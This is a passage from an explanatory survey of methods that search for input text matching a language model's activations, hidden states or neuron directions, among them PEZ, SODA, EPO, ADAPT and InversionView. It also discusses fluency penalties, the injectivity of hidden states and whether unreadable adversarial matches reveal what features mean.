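Some algorithms project to real tokens after every step, so that the loss is always computed on real text. But if a step is too short to make a different token the nearest one, projection undoes it. In the "boat" example, a search at "lamp" with a step size of 0.05 moves from (0, 1) to (0.3, 1.9). The nearest token is still "lamp", so the search returns to (0, 1) and repeats the same step forever.

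Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, solve this by keeping a continuous copy of the text. Their algorithm, PEZ, repeats three steps:

1. Find the nearest token to each continuous vector.
2. Run the model on those tokens and compute the gradient there.
3. Apply the gradient to the continuous vectors.

Short steps now add up, so PEZ moves on from (0.3, 1.9) to (0.6, 2.8), where "door" is the nearest token. The gradient at "door" then pushes it back, and it alternates between the two tokens. It never reaches "boat" because every gradient in this toy model lies along the same line. Gradients in a real model are more varied, but PEZ is still not guaranteed to reach the right token.

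In one experiment, Wen and colleagues matched a single vector from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that give a picture and its caption similar vectors. PEZ searched for eight tokens whose vector was close to that of a given picture. The results were part gibberish, but for a picture of a campfire under the night sky they included "milkyway" and "campfire". The researchers then fed the tokens to an image generator that uses the same text network, and used a different CLIP model to measure how similar the new picture was to the original. On one collection of web images, the similarity score was 0.70 for PEZ and only 0.41 for free embedding vectors, although free vectors are not limited to the embeddings of real tokens and so can match the target more closely.

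Longer strings always came closer to the target vector, but the pictures generated from them were best at around 16 tokens. Wen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the extra tokens improved the match with one network but added nothing about the picture that another network could use.

Restricting the search to real tokens lowered accuracy on classification tasks. GPT-2 Large sorted news stories with 77% accuracy using ten tokens found by PEZ, compared with 93% using ten free vectors. On film reviews, accuracy was 88% with the tokens and 93% with the vectors.

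### SODA

*GPT, But Backwards* returns to softmax mixtures and changes the optimiser. Its algorithm, Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam or SODA, starts with every score at zero, so that each position is an even blend of the whole vocabulary. Each round then has five parts:

1. Convert the scores to weights with a softmax at temperature 0.05, run the model on the mixtures, and compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to each score z.
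2. Update the scores with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square: m ← 0.9m + 0.1g and v ← 0.995v + 0.005g². The new score is z − 0.065m/√v.
3. Multiply every score by 0.9.
4. Take the highest-scoring token at each position, run the model on that text, and stop if the loss is practically zero.
5. Every 50 rounds, set m and v back to zero. Every 1,500 rounds, also replace the scores with small random numbers.

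Adam's averages start at zero and are too small in the early rounds. The standard version corrects for this bias, but SODA does not. Since v grows more slowly than m, omitting the correction lengthens the steps. With a constant gradient, the correction would keep m/√v at 1. Without it, the ratio is 1.4 in the first round, rises to about 3 after a dozen rounds, and is still 2.1 after 50, when the reset starts the cycle again before the steps can shrink to the length of ordinary Adam's.

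Multiplying by 0.9 makes the scores decay. If the gradient stops raising a token's score, the token loses about two thirds of that score in ten rounds, so an early mistake doesn't keep its weight for long. The check in part 4 deals with the projection gap directly. The mixture doesn't have to match the target, as long as the highest-scoring tokens do at some point in the search.

The main test used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, and 10,000 texts of one to ten random tokens. SODA had up to 100,000 rounds to recover each text exactly. The researchers also tested versions without some of the parts:

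| Version | Texts recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| All parts | 79.5% |
| With Adam's usual bias correction | 45.5% |
| Without resets | 44.2% |
| Without decay | 20.0% |
| Softmax mixtures with ordinary Adam | 23.4% |
| Free embedding vectors with ordinary Adam | 24.6% |

Softmax mixtures alone did no better than free embeddings, so the improvement comes from the way SODA updates the scores. Decay matters most. Without it, the other two changes to the optimiser made the results slightly worse, perhaps because long steps help only if their effects fade over time.

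The comparison with free embeddings is less reliable because that version used SODA's step size and averaging constants, which may not suit it. According to the published pseudocode, it also stopped as soon as the continuous vectors matched the target, even if the nearest tokens did not, so some of its failures may be cases like "lamp". The 79.5% is an average over texts of very different lengths. SODA recovered every text of up to three tokens and 98.5% of those with five, but only 66% of those with eight and 14% of those with ten.

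SODA's target in this test was the model's output logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token, rather than a hidden state. TinyStories-33M computes all 50,257 logits from the final hidden state at the last position, a vector of 768 numbers, so the logits contain no more information than that vector. The optimiser needs only a gradient and would work the same way with the distance to a hidden state from any layer, or with the activation of a neuron, direction or latent. But the stopping rule works only for targets with a known best value, so a search that maximises an activation would have to run for a fixed number of rounds and keep the best real text it had tested.

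## Keeping the text readable and the search from getting stuck

Searches that maximise an activation usually end in gibberish, probably because readable texts are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Thompson and colleagues measured how well Pythia-12B predicts 12-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. The mean cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p over the probabilities p that the model gives to successive tokens, was 3.7. This is the same uncertainty as a choice among e^3.7, or about 40, equally likely tokens, a number called the perplexity. Twelve such choices allow about 10^19 texts, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^56 texts of that length. A search that scores only activation isn't restricted to the smaller set.

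Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, trace the problem to a missing term. They look for a question q that makes a model give a chosen answer a. GCG maximises P(a | q), the probability of the answer given the question. By Bayes' rule, however, the most probable question for a given answer is the one that minimises

−log P(a | q) − log P(q),

and P(q), the probability of the question itself, is tiny for gibberish. They ran both versions on 371 pairs of questions and answers. Without the second term, GCG found strings that made the answer more probable than the real question did. With it, the answer was about as probable as after the real question, but the strings were still far from fluent. One search for a question with the answer "Roger Federer" ended at "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel".

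The text became nearly as fluent as real questions only when the search also began from a readable question, which a second model had generated backwards from the answer. A better objective is therefore not enough by itself, possibly because a search that changes one token at a time cannot get from a random string to a sentence.

### Where single swaps stall

*BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) gives a clear example of a search getting stuck. The search had to recover the third line of a famous four-line poem by Li Bai, "I raise my head and gaze at the bright moon," which comes before the last line, "I lower my head and think of home." It started from the poem's first line, about moonlight before the bed, which is a natural way to begin quoting the poem but does not lead into the last line. In Chinese, the first and third lines each have five characters and differ in every position. Changing one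 character at a time produces mixtures of the two that make no sense, and the search found nothing better than the line it started with.

Their remedy is parallel tempering. A search of this kind sometimes accepts a swap that lowers the text's log-probability. If the drop is ΔU, the chance of accepting the swap is roughly exp(−ΔU/T), where T is a temperature. For a drop of 10, that is about 1 in 22,000 at T = 1 and 1 in 150 at T = 2. Zhou and Ou ran nine searches in parallel at temperatures from 1 to 2 and let neighbouring searches exchange texts. The searches at higher temperatures could cross the barrier, and the good texts they found could then move down to the coldest search, which recovered the third line. Together, the nine searches used nine times as much computation as the single search, so a longer single search might also have worked.

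A fluency penalty can make such traps harder to escape. In the "kayak" example, swapping in "kay" alone lowered the activation, and under a penalty it also lowers the fluency score, because half a word is improbable text. Thompson and colleagues mention two-token words as a particular weakness of their algorithm.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

That algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization or EPO, adds a fluency penalty to GCG and searches with a whole population of texts. It scores a text x of n tokens by

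S_λ(x) = f(x) − λC(x), with C(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where f(x) is the activation, C(x) is the mean cross-entropy and λ is the strength of the penalty.

In the Bayesian formula, both terms are log-probabilities, so they can simply be added. There is no natural exchange rate between activation and fluency. At λ = 1, one unit of cross-entropy costs as much as one unit of activation, which is a severe penalty for a neuron that peaks at 3 and a negligible one for a latent that peaks at 100. Thompson and colleagues had no reliable rule for choosing λ in advance, so EPO uses eight values at once, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. The population has one text for each value. All eight start as random strings of 12 tokens, and each round has three steps:

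1. Make 32 children of each text by single-token swaps, as in GCG, but with shortlists based on the gradient of S_λ, which includes the fluency term.
2. Run the model on all 256 children to get their activation and cross-entropy.
3. For each λ, keep the child with the highest S_λ.

A child of any text can win at any λ, and can win at more than one. When Thompson and colleagues let each child win only once, the results were much worse.

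EPO restarts every 30 rounds to get out of local optima. It draws a λ at random between 0.667 and 6, keeps the text that scores best at that value, and discards the other seven. The new population is worse at first, but within ten rounds it usually does better than the old one at every level of fluency. Because a restart continues from an existing text, it can't help much if all eight have become variants of the same poor solution.

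A full run of 300 rounds takes 200 seconds and tests 300 × 8 × 32 = 76,800 candidates, or one every 2.6 milliseconds. Changing one token in a 12-token text can produce about 600,000 different texts, so the full run tests only about an eighth as many candidates as trying every one-token change to a single text would.

The fluency penalty matters most when many different texts would satisfy the search. *GPT, But Backwards*, where the goal is to recover one exact input, reports that fluency played a very minor role.

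### The trade-off between activation and fluency

EPO returns the texts for which it found no other text with both a higher activation and a lower cross-entropy. The two values, plotted against each other, form a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. One run on a neuron in layer 27 of Pythia-12B produced these texts, among others. For three values of λ, the last column shows which text on the curve has the highest score.

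| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy | Best at |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wont get it. I think Jace is the best." | −0.11 | 3.2 | |
| "wont get it. I think Jace is the best m" | 2.27 | 3.4 | λ = 10 |
| "wont win it. I think Jace is the best m" | 2.66 | 3.6 | λ = 1 |
| "wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m" | 3.02 | 4.1 | |
| "selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m" | 4.59 | 7.4 | λ = 0.1 |

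Replacing the final full stop with "m" produces half of the total gain in activation and barely reduces fluency. Gaining the last 1.6 units of activation raises cross-entropy by 3.2 units. The curve indicates that the "m" matters, which someone who saw only the most activating text could not tell.

The curve also varies from run to run. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the neuron that responds to "for example", each time from different random strings. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among texts with a cross-entropy below 5, the highest activation ranged from 0 to 8.6. A curve from one run is therefore a lower bound on how active the neuron can be at each level of fluency.

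In their experience, a shortlist of 32 tokens instead of 512 made the search converge faster but produced much less fluent text. They also found the texts easier to understand when a larger model computed the cross-entropy, which is possible as long as both models split text into the same tokens.

### Cross-entropy as a measure of fluency

Thompson and colleagues count a text as ordinary if its cross-entropy is below 6, about two standard deviations above the mean for 12-token passages of the Pile. In *ContextBench*, a set of 715 tasks for algorithms that rewrite text to trigger a latent or a behaviour, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) accept cross-entropies between 3 and 9. They chose this range to match human writing, but it is generous. A cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100, compared with about 400 for 6.

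To check the measure, they asked five people to rate the fluency of 80 texts from 0 to 5. Texts with lower cross-entropy tended to get higher average ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This is strong evidence that cross-entropy separates gibberish from prose, but weaker evidence that it tracks finer differences. The texts ranged from raw EPO output to sentences by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get.

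The lower limit of 3 is needed because repetitive text can have a very low cross-entropy. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that even a sentence of random tokens goes from a probability near zero to a probability near one when it is repeated often enough. Without this limit, a search on a latent that responds to "magnet" could repeat the word and do well on both activation and fluency.

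Other biases particularly affect short texts. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones and that punctuation marks can change the value a lot. Most searches for features return only 10 or 12 tokens, so one full stop may determine which candidate the search selects.

Cross-entropy also penalises originality. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares the perplexity of several passages written by models. A passage full of repetitions and one with very simple vocabulary had the lowest perplexity, and a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest. This is a serious drawback for interpretability, where the main reason to search instead of scanning a corpus is to find combinations that people rarely write.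 A caption that mentions both horses and motorcycles would score worse because it is unusual, although it reveals more about the "race" neuron than a caption about horses.

### Proposing tokens that the model expects

A search can also avoid gibberish by proposing likely tokens. Cardoso and colleagues adapted BEAST, a 2024 algorithm for attacking chatbots, which builds a text from left to right by beam search. Their version keeps 128 partial texts. At each step, it samples 32 possible next tokens for each text from the model's predictions, then keeps the 128 extended texts with the highest activation. Ten steps test about 41,000 candidates without a backward pass, and the forward pass that scores a text also produces the predictions for its next token.

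Every token is now plausible after the ones before it, so the search needs no λ. It can also find some two-token words, such as "kayak". If a partial text ends in "kay", the model is likely to predict "ak" next, provided that "kay" was active enough to stay among the 128.

BEAST's weakness is that it can't revise what it has written. Cardoso and colleagues usually read the activation at the last token, and each step adds a new last token. They point out that for a latent that responds only to "foo", the search would keep adding "foo" when it should be improving the words before it.

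Later versions of EPO therefore use the model's predictions for edits anywhere in the text. A logit-swap replaces a token with one to which the model assigns a high probability given the preceding words, though the new token may not fit the words that follow. Insertions choose the new token the same way, and deletions remove a token. In the version Cardoso and colleagues tested, half of the edits were ordinary gradient-guided swaps, 20% were logit-swaps, and insertions and deletions made up 15% each.

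Nando Tezoh and colleagues use similar edits in a sampler that accepts or rejects each one at random, with probabilities that favour likely questions and likely answers. It accepts only about 2% of them. For "Roger Federer" it produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". This is readable, but fluency doesn't bring a text closer to the original, which here was a question about the most Wimbledon singles titles. Much of the fluency also comes from the starting question, since GCG with the extra term did nearly as well from the same start.

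### Rewriting many tokens at once

Graham and colleagues developed two extensions of EPO for cases like the poem, where a better text is several swaps away and every text in between is worse. Both use another model to make a larger change, then return to gradient-guided swaps.

Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current texts, ranked by activation, with instructions to look for common patterns, write grammatical paraphrases of the best texts, and try different guesses about what triggers the latent. GPT-4o gets no description of the latent. The new texts join the population and are kept only if they score well, so a wrong guess does little harm.

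On a task that involved rewriting a sentence in a story, the mean cross-entropy was 8.5 with GPT-4o as the helper. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini it was 5.4, but the texts had less effect on the target. Graham and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini mostly smoothed the language, while GPT-4o stayed closer to the text EPO had found.

EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that seem to matter and replaces the rest. Every 15 rounds, it freezes the quarter of the tokens where the latent is most active, and freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25%. LLaDA, a diffusion language model that can fill gaps using the words on both sides, then rewrites the other tokens. In a text of 36 tokens, the length used for latents, this keeps about 16 tokens and replaces about 20.

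A latent can be most active at one token because of a word much earlier in the text, and if only the active token is frozen, the search can still change that word. Freezing also requires an activation for every token, so Graham and colleagues did not use it on the story task, where the target was the model's prediction of a single word.

LLaDA and GPT-4o add little time to EPO. In the reported measurements, 150 rounds of EPO took about 160 seconds, LLaDA added about 6 seconds, and GPT-4o added about 20. Among texts within the accepted range of cross-entropy, EPO-Assist reached a higher activation than plain EPO on 57% of the latents, and EPO-Inpainting did so on 60%.

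### Starting text and separate groups

Cardoso and colleagues tested how much the starting text affects the result of a search. They chose two of the six starting texts from an earlier experiment with GCG: the one that had led to the highest activations on average, written by a language model, and the one that had led to the lowest, a random string. They ran GCG three times from each on 50 mostly difficult latents. The model-written start gave the better result in 62% of configurations. But a good start guarantees little, because runs from the same text in this experiment differed by a median of 0.20 times the dataset maximum.

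The 62% comes from comparing one text of each kind. These were the best and worst of six, so the figure may overstate the usual advantage of model-written text. If so, there is more reason to run several independent searches than to prefer any particular starting point.

EPO loses most of that independence because its eight texts compete in a single pool. Cardoso and colleagues observed that the texts quickly become slight variations of one another, as four of the five in the table above are. Most of the computation then goes into searching among fluent versions of one idea.

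Their own algorithm, ADAPT, is designed to prevent this. It has four main parts:

- **Beam-search starts.** Three separate beam searches write the first texts, so the main search does not have to begin from random strings. They can insert tokens in the middle as well as at the end, which avoids the "foo foo foo" problem.
- **Separate groups.** Texts from the three beam searches never displace each other entirely. Each group has two guaranteed places for its best texts so far. The remaining places go to the candidates that improve most on their group's best, with a limit on how many one group can take.
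- **Mixed edits.** Each round uses either gradient-guided swaps or logit-swaps, with equal probability. Logit-swaps can reach the punctuation and formatting marks that the gradient undervalues.
- **A late fluency penalty.** The penalty starts near zero and rises along an S-shaped curve to a maximum of λ = 3. It can also be set to apply only to cross-entropy above a chosen threshold.

The reason for adding the penalty late comes from another of their experiments. Thompson and colleagues had suggested that using several penalty strengths helps a search avoid local optima. Cardoso and colleagues added a constant penalty to GCG, with λ between 0.3 and 9, and found that stronger penalties led to lower activations across the 50 latents. The penalty therefore hindered the search in their tests, though whether it makes the results easier for people to interpret is a separate question. Their finding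 does not fully refute Thompson and colleagues' suggestion, because they tested one strength at a time, without EPO's exchange of texts between strengths.

ADAPT reached higher activations than GCG on 70% of 486 latents. Cardoso and colleagues compared only the complete algorithm with other methods, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the starts, the groups or the mixed edits.

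## What a match can prove in theory

Better algorithms find texts whose activations are closer to the target, but how much a close match proves depends on the target. In principle, only one text produces a given hidden state, while an enormous number of texts can strongly activate the same direction.

### Why a hidden state identifies its text

Several steps inside a language model discard information. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales each vector to a standard size and so removes differences in length. It would be reasonable to expect that two different texts sometimes end up with the same hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this almost never happens. Their theorem covers models in which attention looks only backward, under four conditions:

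- The vocabulary is finite and texts have a maximum length.
- Every component is real-analytic, which means that it is smooth and equals a power series around each point. Softmax qualifies, and so do most of the nonlinear functions in current MLPs.
- The parameters start at random values from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

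Under these conditions, with probability one, any two different texts have different last-token hidden states in the final layer. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends this result to each earlier layer, unless the architecture forces two texts to have the same last-token hidden state there for all parameter values. If the last token's hidden state identifies the text, so does the full sequence of hidden states, because it includes that state.

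The proof treats the distance between two texts' hidden states as a real-analytic function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Suppose a toy model has one parameter θ, and one text gives θ² while another gives θ + 2. The two coincide only at θ = 2 and θ = −1, and a random real number has probability zero of being either. Nikolaou and colleagues show that the distance is not zero everywhere by constructing one choice of parameters that separates the two texts, for instance by making the last position attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. There are finitely many pairs of texts, so the parameters that make any pair coincide still form a set with no volume. Finally, they show that a gradient step cannot flatten a region of parameters into a set with no volume, though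 it can stretch or bend the region.

The theorem assumes numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round them. If each of the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 hidden state uses 16 bits, the vector has 2^12,288 possible values, or about 10^3,699. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens, which allows about 10^4,814 texts, so some texts must share a hidden state. Von Strauss also points out that the proof does not cover some common training practices, such as clipping large gradients and updating parameters at low precision.

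In practice, exact collisions seem to be extremely rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last hidden states of 100,000 passages of prose and code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collision in any layer of the models they tested. They then took the ten passages whose hidden states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collision among the resulting 343 billion pairs per model. Von Strauss found none in Llama-3 and Qwen models, even after rounding hidden states to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in the deeper layers.

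### What a near match leaves open

A search often stops close to the target without reaching it. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that different texts can have arbitrarily close hidden states. Repeating the last token of a text changes the final hidden state less and less as the text gets longer, provided that the model's information about position fades with distance.

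A toy model that averages its tokens shows why. For a 0 followed by n ones, the average is n/(n + 1). Adding another 1 changes the average by about 0.008 when n is 10, but by only 0.00001 when n is 300. Many language models run in a 16-bit format that would store the averages for 300 and 301 ones as the same number. Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model from Google, for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero. At about 300 digits it began to answer "one", as the theory would predict if the final zero had too little influence on the hidden state.

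These results are compatible with the theorem, which guarantees that the distance is above zero but sets no minimum. Von Strauss measured the distance between two texts' hidden states per differing token. For the pairs that were hardest to separate, this distance shrank as the texts got longer.

A near match can still identify a text if the searcher knows how far apart the candidate texts' hidden states are. A searcher who has the target hidden state for every position and knows the earlier tokens can try every token in the vocabulary at the next position and measure the smallest distance Δ between any two of the resulting states. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the right token still gives the state closest to the target if the target is off by less than Δ/2. Their algorithm SIPIT relies on this to recover text from imprecise hidden states.

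If we have only the final vector, finding the equivalent of Δ would require running the model on every possible text. We can measure distances in a sample of texts instead, but they vary greatly between layers. Among Nikolaou and colleagues' 100,000 passages, the closest pair in Llama-3.1 8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. A candidate 0.1 from the target is therefore closer than any two of those passages were in the last layer, but in the first layer two different passages were only a hundredth of that distance apart.

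A unique solution can still be hard to find. A combination lock has one correct code, but trying a nearly correct code doesn't show that it is close. Słowikowski and Majewski likewise say that recovery has a single correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the final vector alone to future work.

### How many texts match a direction

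When the target is a direction, a text has to match only one number instead of 768, so far more texts qualify. Thompson and colleagues measure activations in standard deviations above the average for random strings, and give 7.5 as an example of a value that random sampling would practically never reach. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution, about one random string in 30 trillion would exceed 7.5. (They say one in a trillion, which is too high.) But there are about 10^56 strings of 12 tokens, so between 10^42 and 10^43 of them would exceed it.

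The Gaussian is only an illustration. Thompson and colleagues estimated the average and standard deviation from 1,024 random strings, too few to show anything about values that occur once in trillions, so the true number of matches could be much larger or smaller. Even a very selective target can have a huge number of matches. If a latent responds only to one particular token at the last position, the other 11 tokens can be anything, and about 5 × 10^51 strings activate it.

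There are roughly 10^19 readable texts of this length. If their activations had the same Gaussian distribution, a few hundred thousand would exceed 7.5 standard deviations, but unreadable matches would outnumber these readable ones by about 10^37 to one. So an unreadable result is poor evidence that the direction has no readable meaning.

### What the matching texts have in common

With so many matches, it makes more sense to ask what they share than what any one of them contains. The preimage of a target is the set of all inputs whose activation lies within a stated tolerance of it. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, write it as

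B = {x ∈ X : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε},

where z is the target, f(x) is the activation that x produces, X is the set of allowed inputs, D is a measure of distance and ε is the tolerance. They propose that an activation encodes whatever the inputs in its preimage have in common. Suppose "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" produce nearly the same vector, and sentences about other people do not. The vector then encodes that the subject is John, and nothing about leave or dogs.

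The definition needs a tolerance above zero. With ε = 0, the preimage of a final hidden state would normally contain one text, by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, so every hidden state would count as encoding every detail of its text. Huang and colleagues give an example where this would be misleading. In a small model that adds three-digit numbers, the hidden state at the plus sign varies slightly with the number before it, and the closest matches to one such state all began with the same two digits. But these states differed from each other by at most 0.0184 of their length, and replacing the state with its average hardly changed the model's answers, so the model did not use the digits at that point even though they were recoverable in principle.

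Huang and colleagues cannot list the preimage when X is large, so they sample from it. They train a decoder to reconstruct inputs from activations, and make its outputs more varied by adding noise to the target and sampling less likely tokens. They run every output through the original model to check whether its activation is within the tolerance. Because of this check, the decoder only has to propose texts, and a search algorithm could do the same job if its results were varied enough.

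Variety matters because a single text has many properties, and the target may depend on any of them. Suppose half of all allowed inputs contain a comma, and commas have no effect on the target. A single matching text will contain a comma half the time, but ten independent matches will all contain one only 1 time in 1,024. If all ten do, the comma probably matters. Ten slight variations of one text, like the texts at the end of an EPO run, provide little more evidence than a single text.

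### InversionView's case studies

Huang and colleagues tried the method on four tasks. In the first, a two-layer model reads a string such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" and predicts how many times the letter after the bar occurs before it, here eight. Before the first MLP, the hidden state at the final "g" of a string with three g's was about as close to the states for strings with four g's as to the states for other strings with three. After the MLP, only strings with three g's were in the preimage. At the colon in the next layer, strings in which a different letter occurred three times also matched, so the hidden state there encoded the count but little about which letter was counted.

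The second task was to supply the name that ends a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Mary and John are at a store and John hands over a drink, the missing name is "Mary". Other researchers had already used specially designed experiments to work out the roles of 26 of GPT-2's attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention steps. InversionView led to a different interpretation for only three of them, all of which had been difficult to interpret with the earlier methods.

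The addition model was a harder test because no one knew in advance how it got its answers. The preimages indicated which heads move the hundreds digits to the equals sign and which one moves the tens digits. They also indicated that the model does not reliably pass on a carry from the ones column when it predicts the first digit of the answer. In 345 + 256, the tens digits add up to 9, so the carry from 5 + 6 decides whether the answer starts with 5 or 6. Huang and colleagues found that this failure accounted for all of the model's errors on the first digit.

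A preimage shows which differences between inputs affect an activation, but not whether later layers use those differences. To test their readings of the preimages in the counting and addition models, they therefore replaced activations with those from a different input and recorded how the output changed. The results agreed with their readings.

The fourth task was recalling facts with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One preimage contained texts related to Canada. It included York University, which is in Toronto, and excluded the University of York, which is in England, but it also included "U of York". When Huang and colleagues had the model complete "U of York is located in", Toronto was among its top predictions, so the odd match reflected a real confusion in the model.

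The choice of tolerance affects how much detail a preimage shows. For one activation in the sum 550 + 737, all matches closer than 0.009 had 5 as the first hundreds digit and 7 as the second. At a slightly larger tolerance, the two digits could change places, and at a still larger one, only the 5 remained. Huang and colleagues argue that these readings are consistent and differ only in detail. But they chose tolerances at which they could see a coherent concept, so the coherence is not independent evidence that they read the activation correctly.

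A sample can also be too narrow. If the decoder never produces certain inputs, the inputs it does produce will seem to have more in common than the full preimage does. The addition task has only 810,000 possible inputs, so Huang and colleagues could check all of them for eight activations, and they found no close match that the decoder was unlikely to produce. They couldn't do this for GPT-2 XL, where the decoder often found too few varied texts within a tolerance of 0.1, so they raised the tolerance to 0.25. The shortage may mean that close matches did not exist or that the decoder missed them.

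The result also depends on which inputs are allowed. Huang and colleagues mostly used valid instances of a task, whereas the searches in earlier sections can return any string of tokens. Suppose a direction responds to French and no other real sentences, but also to many meaningless strings. The direction encodes French if X contains only real sentences, but if X contains every string, the matches have nothing in common that a person could name. The meaningless strings are adversarial matches, which reach the target without having the property it normally signals. Researchers disagree about whether such strings are evidence of what a feature is.

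### The argument that unreadable matches are informative

When a searcher changes the tokens and the activation rises, nobody disputes that the change caused the rise. On one argument, if a feature is whatever makes a neuron or direction active, then the string is an example of that feature, whether or not people find it sensible.

The best evidence for this view comes from image classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that a classifier will use any pattern that helps predict the label, and does not favour visible features such as tails or ears over equally predictive patterns that people cannot see. To test this, they changed each training image very slightly so that a classifier put it in the wrong class, then relabelled it with that class, so that every label looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network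 only on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

The new network often gave the right answer, though it should have failed if the slight changes were meaningless. On a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was right 63% of the time when the wrong labels were random, compared with 95% after normal training. In a stricter version, every image from one class had the same wrong label, so any visible shape would teach the network the wrong answer. It was still right 44% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

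*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study of the same results, concludes that the patterns are useful for predicting labels in natural data even though people cannot recognise them. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most of the images, so the patterns may sometimes be partly recognisable to people.

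Ilyas and colleagues conclude that if a model relies on patterns that people cannot see, any method that makes explanations look natural will hide part of what the model uses. A fluency penalty is open to this criticism because it removes strange strings whether or not their strangeness matters.

But the experiment shows only that adversarial changes to images carry useful information on average. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that do not depend on such patterns and from which a new network learns nothing useful. So there are at least two kinds of adversarial image, and an unreadable string could resemble either.

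### The argument from interference

The opposing argument begins with the overlap between features in a network that has more features than dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the hidden state as a sum of feature directions vᵢ, each of length 1 and multiplied by its strength aᵢ. The activation of direction vⱼ is then

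vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ).

The first term is the strength of the feature itself. The sum that follows is interference, the contribution of every other feature that overlaps with it.

Suppose 50 unrelated features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the target direction. In ordinary text, perhaps three are active with strength 2, which adds 0.6 to the activation. In a string where all 50 are active with strength 2, interference adds 10, and the direction looks strongly active even though its own feature is absent. Subtracting a constant, say 1, from a neuron's input can protect against the ordinary case. Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that this protection fails when someone coordinates many small contributions, and that an attacker can do this at every layer.

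Experiments on small networks support this account. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that vulnerability to adversarial inputs more than tripled as features began to overlap, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps to calculate the most effective attack, which had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with attacks found by gradient search. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it arranged the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

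They also tested image classifiers, with a narrow layer before the output to force the ten classes to overlap. When that layer had two dimensions, the overlaps predicted attacks' side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on the wider networks, and Stevinson and colleagues conclude that interference is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only cause. None of these experiments used language models. Text also gives a searcher less freedom than an image, because there may be no tokens that activate exactly the right 50 features together.

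The argument also depends on the premise that a model's response to strings unlike its training data reveals little about how it normally functions. Training rewards a model for handling ordinary text, where few features are active at once, and hardly ever penalises false activations on strings that do not occur in such text. Thompson and colleagues accept a version of this concern, warning that the texts that most strongly activate a neuron or direction may not represent what it typically does. The premise is weaker for security research, where an attacker may deliberately use unusual strings.

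Both arguments can be right about the same string, because its tokens may cause the activation through interference. The causal argument therefore proves that the string activates the direction, but not that the model uses the direction to represent anything the string contains.

### Observations that would separate the two

Training a new network on adversarial inputs, as Ilyas and colleagues did, cannot show whether interference produced the attacks. Gorton and Lewis suggest another explanation for the result, that the attacks worked by activating combinations of other features that were useful in themselves. A network trained on those combinations could learn something about ordinary images even if interference had produced every attack.

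Checking whether the string affects the model's output doesn't distinguish the feature from interference either, because later layers that read the direction will respond to a high activation from either source. The strings found by Melamed and colleagues, which had the same effect on a model as an ordinary prompt, could therefore be explained by either.

Testing the string on a second model, trained separately on similar data, is more informative. A pattern that is useful in the data should often work there too, while interference depends on how each model arranges its features. But Stevinson and colleagues found that the data can influence this arrangement. In their small networks, 5% of attacks carried over to a second network when the input features were independent, and 98% did when the features were correlated in a way that made every network arrange them almost identically. So failure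 on the second model points towards interference, but success could come from either a useful pattern or interference.

Another test is to find passages in a corpus that contain the unusual parts of a string, and see whether the target is more active there than in similar passages without them. The optimised string for the "race" neuron passes, because the neuron responds to horse racing and to motorcycle racing separately. If interference caused the match, each part should have only a small effect, and the activation should be high only when many unrelated parts occur together. The test has to keep together parts that form a unit, such as the two halves of "kayak".

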